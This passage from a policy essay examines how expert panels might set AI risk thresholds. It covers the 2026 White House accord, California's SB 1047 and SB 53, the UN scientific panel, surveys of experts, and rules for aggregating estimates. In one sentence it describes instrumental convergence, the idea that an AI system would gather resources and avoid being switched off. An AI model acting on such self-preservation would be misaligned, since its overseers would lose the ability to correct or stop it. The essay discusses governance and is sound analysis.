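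The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, also leaves the drafting to companies. The agreement is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They will also hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The document names no common auditor or test method, and the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

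These controls are meant to check, among other things, that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. A minimum standard for them would cover how closely a company monitors its models and would not need to set a limit on acceptable risk.

The government's own body, the Super Intelligence Force, is a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, so it is not an independent advisory panel. It adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, or by about the start of February 2027 (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*).

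### Panels outside the EU

The strongest panel that any legislature has approved for AI thresholds was never created. It was part of SB 1047, a bill California's legislature passed in 2024 that covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to confirmation by the state senate, including experts on AI safety, weapons of mass destruction and the security of critical infrastructure, and one person each from the AI industry and the open-source community. Legislative leaders would have appointed the other four.

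Each year from 2027, a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model, but its regulations would have needed the board's approval to take effect. This veto goes further than a ceiling rule, because the board could have blocked a lower compute threshold as well as a higher one. If the board and the agency had never agreed, the threshold would have stayed at 10^26 operations.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then asked three academic and policy leaders for advice. The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and urged policymakers to be ready to replace the metric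 as well as update the number.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, keeps the 10^26 figure, adds a revenue test for the heaviest duties, and replaces the board with a much weaker procedure. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must consider outside views, including those of academics and industry, and recommend to the legislature whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". The legislature need not adopt the recommendations or explain why it ignored them, so they have almost no binding force.

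Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of models above 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The statute would fix this threshold, and no outside panel would advise on it. The bill lapses in January 2027 if it has not passed. Meanwhile, the federal government reviews models before release under a scheme that President Trump ordered in June 2026, which Crowell & Moring describes as voluntary.

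The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and produce a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The report is not binding, and the panel would struggle to recommend a limit without being prescriptive. It could still do the part of the job that needs scientists, which is estimating how risk changes with capability.

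The UN could have given governments more say over the wording of the panel's reports. During the negotiations, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) called for a committee of 15 to 20 experts under a council of 40 states. Any state could have added a dissenting footnote to the experts' report, but changing its words would have taken two thirds of the council. The paper also called for a working group to suggest thresholds for capabilities and risk.

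### Who should decide, according to 166 experts

The fullest evidence on what specialists want comes from a survey that researchers at Oxford, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the Centre for the Governance of AI ran in autumn 2024 (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). They invited 379 people, and the 166 who took part rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

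| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A panel of stakeholders | +1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The arrangement closest to current US practice, where companies write their own capability thresholds, came last. The preferred "stakeholder panel" would include governments, companies, academics, civil society and people affected by AI, so it is not an advisory panel of scientists either. Participants were not asked about an independent scientific body, but they rated academic and research institutions highest (+1.43) as a source of input and the general public lowest (+0.66).

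Participants agreed less about method. They rated expert opinion (+0.63), limits from other industries (+0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (+0.59) almost equally as ways to justify a risk threshold. The average response to a strict rule against releasing a model that exceeds a risk threshold was exactly zero, mainly because participants thought current methods of estimating risk were unreliable. They disagreed most over whether any threshold should use training compute. Participants from companies tended to oppose using compute even to pick out models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else tended to support it (+0.79).

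Most of the invitations went to the OECD's own network of AI experts, only 116 people completed the questionnaire, and its questions were based on the assumption that thresholds are worth having. A parallel public consultation on the OECD's website drew 45 people. Twenty-five of them called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, 26 wanted it used only alongside other measures, three thought it sufficient alone, and four strongly opposed it. One respondent wrote of risk thresholds that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

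In 2025 the OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute brought AI companies together with people from the nuclear and aviation industries at a summit workshop. The organisers' summary, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, records a warning that people may mistake a precise probability for a finding and miss the value judgement in it. Some participants doubted that AI could adopt limits as precise as those in nuclear power and aviation, because there is so little data on past AI accidents. Others answered that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds.

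### How far the estimates diverge

Experts disagree much more about AI risk than CASAC's members did about soot. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause an outcome as bad as human extinction, but the median answer was 5% on most versions of the question.

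A panel would do better with narrow questions than with one about the whole future of a technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With stronger safeguards on models and mandatory checks on orders of synthetic DNA, the estimate fell back to about 0.4%.

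This is almost exactly what a threshold panel would have to produce: a risk, the capability that raises it and the safeguards that lower it. The study also shows how such a panel can go wrong. Most participants did not expect a model to match the virologists before 2030, but tests found that one had already done so by April 2025. Their estimates of the danger may have been sound, but a regulator who relied on their timeline would have acted years late.

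Some of the disagreement comes from different views of what AI is. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper on why they disagree about existential risk, and found two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that a system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Panel members might therefore disagree less if they discussed each other's arguments before giving their numbers, though discussion also makes their errors less independent.

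The evidence is thinner than for air pollution or fish stocks for three reasons. The first is that few of the harms have happened. Epidemiologists could count deaths in cities with different levels of soot, but an AI panel would have almost no disasters to count. Public databases of AI incidents depend heavily on voluntary reports, so Ziosi and colleagues warn that they record what attracts attention rather than what is most likely or most severe. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the China-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. It also concluded that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. The members of the EU's panel have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the report's two leaders, as their chair.

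AI also changes faster than anyone can study it. Cod change little from one assessment to the next, but a company may replace a model within months, and a model can become more dangerous after release if someone connects it to better tools. Companies also hold most of the data. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, and that developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of any that go deeper.

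### Seven estimates and one limit

Suppose a regulator asks seven experts for the yearly chance that a new model will cause a defined disaster, and a law sets the limit at 5 × 10^-4, or 1 in 2,000. The experts answer 10^-6, 10^-5, 3 × 10^-5, 10^-4, 3 × 10^-4, 10^-3 and 10^-2. The numbers are invented, but a spread of this kind is plausible given how far real experts differ. Whether the model passes depends on how the regulator combines them:

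| Rule | Result | Does the model pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on whether the risk is below the limit | 5 to 2 | Yes |
| Median estimate | 10^-4 | Yes |
| Geometric mean (the average on a logarithmic scale) | About 10^-4 | Yes |
| Ordinary mean | About 1.6 × 10^-3 | No |
| At most a 25% chance that the true risk exceeds the limit | 29% | No |

The ordinary mean is more than three times the limit. It is the right figure for a regulator who thinks each expert is equally likely to be correct and wants to know the overall chance of disaster, since a one-in-seven chance that the risk is 1% contributes more than 10^-3 by itself. But the most worried expert's estimate makes up 87% of the total. If that person had answered 2 × 10^-3 instead of 10^-2, the mean would have fallen just below the limit and the model would have passed. An answer above 3.5 × 10^-3 from any one member would make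 any model fail, even if the other six put the risk at zero.

As with soot limits, taking the median of the panel's estimates would make it hard for one extreme estimate to control the result. This helps if the most worried member is exaggerating, but it is a problem if that member is right, because the panel would give the same answer whether the highest estimate was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10.

The last rule in the table borrows P* from the fishery councils. It treats the seven estimates as equally likely and counts how many exceed the limit, which is two, or 29%. On a panel of seven, a 25% rule means that at least six members must put the risk below the limit. If the estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true risk exceeds the limit is about 30%, so the small panel size has little effect on the result. But the jury theorem, with each member right 60% of the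 time, gives a 23% chance that a 5 to 2 majority is wrong, and the AI model would narrowly pass. No existing data can show which calculation is better.

These estimates have a standard deviation of about 3 on the logarithmic scale that fisheries scientists use, compared with 0.36 for a well-studied Pacific fish stock. When estimates vary this much, the choice of rule matters more than any single new study.

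Experience would not quickly narrow the range of expert estimates either. Even if the most worried expert is right, there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without a disaster. Ten quiet years should therefore reduce the weight a regulator gives that expert's estimate only from 14.3% to 13.1%. A panel on AI risk could be badly wrong for a long time without anyone being able to tell.

A regulator should choose the rule for turning experts' estimates into a decision before seeing those estimates. Otherwise, the regulator can choose a rule that passes or fails the model at will and still truthfully say that the decision follows from the experts' numbers.

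### Who sets the risk tolerance

A legislature, or a minister who answers to one, should arguably set the limit, because the choice is a value judgement on which experts have no special authority. A published limit would also give scientists less reason to shade their estimates, an effect P* has in fisheries.

However, elected officials may refuse to name a limit and leave the panel to choose one and present it as science, a new version of Wagner's "science charade". The people at risk also do not all vote in the same country. A model released in California could help someone cause an epidemic in India, and no Indian voter would have had a say in the limit.

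The kind of stakeholder panel that the survey's participants preferred might draw in more of those people. But members who represent interests would probably negotiate a number, which is reasonable for a value judgement but not for an estimate. It would make sense for a broad body or a legislature to choose the limit and for a smaller scientific panel to estimate the risk. The fishery councils show the danger in this arrangement, since their members often have a livelihood at stake in the tolerance they choose.

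Whoever sets the limit must also decide whether it applies to each model or to the whole industry. If 40 models each had a 5 × 10^-4 chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 2% a year. An industry-wide limit would cap the total risk, but it would need a rule for dividing that risk among companies, as a fishing catch limit needs quotas. The first companies to release models would have an incentive to use up the allowance.

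### Duty to explain or ceiling

A ceiling rule would forbid the regulator to approve a model whose estimated risk exceeds the limit. The rule is attractive because it would apply even when a government least wants it to, for instance when a rival country has just released a stronger model. Courts could also enforce it without judging the science, as they do with catch limits.

The main argument against a binding ceiling is that, when members' estimates range over four orders of magnitude as in the worked example, the ceiling depends heavily on how they are averaged, and the averaging method gains legal force. Companies that lost a market because of one member's estimate would attack that member, and governments would have more reason to choose compliant members. In the United States, *Braidwood* would also limit how independent the members of such a federal panel could be.

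A duty to explain is easier to defend while the evidence is so poor. The regulator could be required to publish reasons only when it approves a model that fails the panel's rule, and remain free to be stricter than the panel. In the example, however, the regulator could simply quote the five of seven experts who did not put the risk above the limit. The duty would achieve little unless the regulator also had to show which step in the other two experts' reasoning is wrong.

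Panel members need to set out the steps behind their risk estimates. Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, which split a risk into linked questions, each with its own probability, and update the total as new evidence arrives. For phishing, the questions might include how many attackers would use a model, how much more convincing it would make their messages, and how often people would fall for them. Two experts whose totals differ a hundredfold might disagree about only one step, which a test could perhaps settle. But a chain of guesses can look more rigorous than one guess, and it leaves out any route to disaster that nobody thought of.

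A minority of the panel, perhaps two of seven members, could also be able to require an outside audit or another round of tests without being able to block the release. A false alarm would delay the release by a few weeks, so it seems reasonable to require fewer votes for an audit than for a refusal. A company racing its competitors would object to the delay, and two determined opponents of AI on the panel could impose it on every model.

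### Appointments, terms and industry ties

The events at CASAC and the federal vaccine committee show why it matters who can dismiss a panel's members. An AI panel would be at least as exposed to political pressure, because the industry is richer and governments treat AI as a matter of national rivalry. Splitting appointments between the governor and the legislature, as SB 1047 proposed, makes it harder for one official to remake the panel, though not if the same party controls both. Allowing members to be removed only for cause protects the panel more.

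Morse and colleagues proposed renewable two-year terms for panel members, the same as the EU panel's. Short terms suit a field in which expertise goes out of date quickly and good people can spare little time. But a member who wants a second term has an incentive to avoid displeasing whoever grants it. A non-renewable term of four or five years, with a seat or two opening each year, removes that incentive and still brings in newcomers.

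Industry ties are harder to handle, because many of the people who understand the most capable models work for the companies that build them, used to, or hope to. Conflict of interest in setting thresholds was the survey's second-strongest point of agreement (+1.54). SB 1047 nonetheless reserved a board seat for the industry. A panel without insiders might misjudge what a model can do or what a safeguard costs.

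Morse and colleagues would bar from the main committee anyone who works for a company or a government, or earns significant consulting fees from one. They would admit former employees to the committee and allow up to three experts with industry ties on each working group. Brundage and colleagues, writing about auditors, want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and oversight. It seems best for a panel of seven to take evidence from company scientists at length but give them no vote. Shares need the same scrutiny as salaries, since a former employee may still own a large stake in the company whose model the panel is reviewing.

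### Access and speed

The quality of a panel's advice is limited by the evidence its members see, and most members of the EU's panel may have to vote without seeing a company's evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors get secure access to staff, training records and the internals of models, with only a few people allowed to see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises. They grade audits on four levels, by how much the auditor takes on trust. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet do that in practice.

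Companies have a legitimate reason for secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon is itself dangerous. But secrecy weakens a regulator's duty to explain its decisions, because it can't give its full reasons without publishing the evidence. A workable arrangement might give all voting members the full file and the public a redacted version that includes every member's estimate. The auditors whom the accord's signatories are hiring could supply some of the evidence, although a company that picks and pays its auditor has influence over it.

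How quickly a panel should work depends on which threshold it is revising. A five-year cycle like CASAC's would be far too slow for capability thresholds, as the virology forecast shows. Survey participants wanted regular checks on whether systems exceed the thresholds (+1.41) and a fresh check with each new version (+1.30). Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings expire automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. A panel's estimate could likewise expire whenever a company gives a model new tools or a safeguard fails.

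Frequent revision also has drawbacks. Companies plan large training runs many months ahead, and a limit that changes every quarter is hard to plan around. It also gives officials more chances to ask a panel with new members for a different answer. The risk tolerance does not need to change that often, because people's views on acceptable danger do not change with each new model. A legislature could fix it for, say, five years and let the panel revise the capability thresholds twice a year, or sooner after a serious incident. The compute threshold, which only determines which models the panel reviews, could change whenever the panel found that it was missing dangerous models or catching harmless ones.
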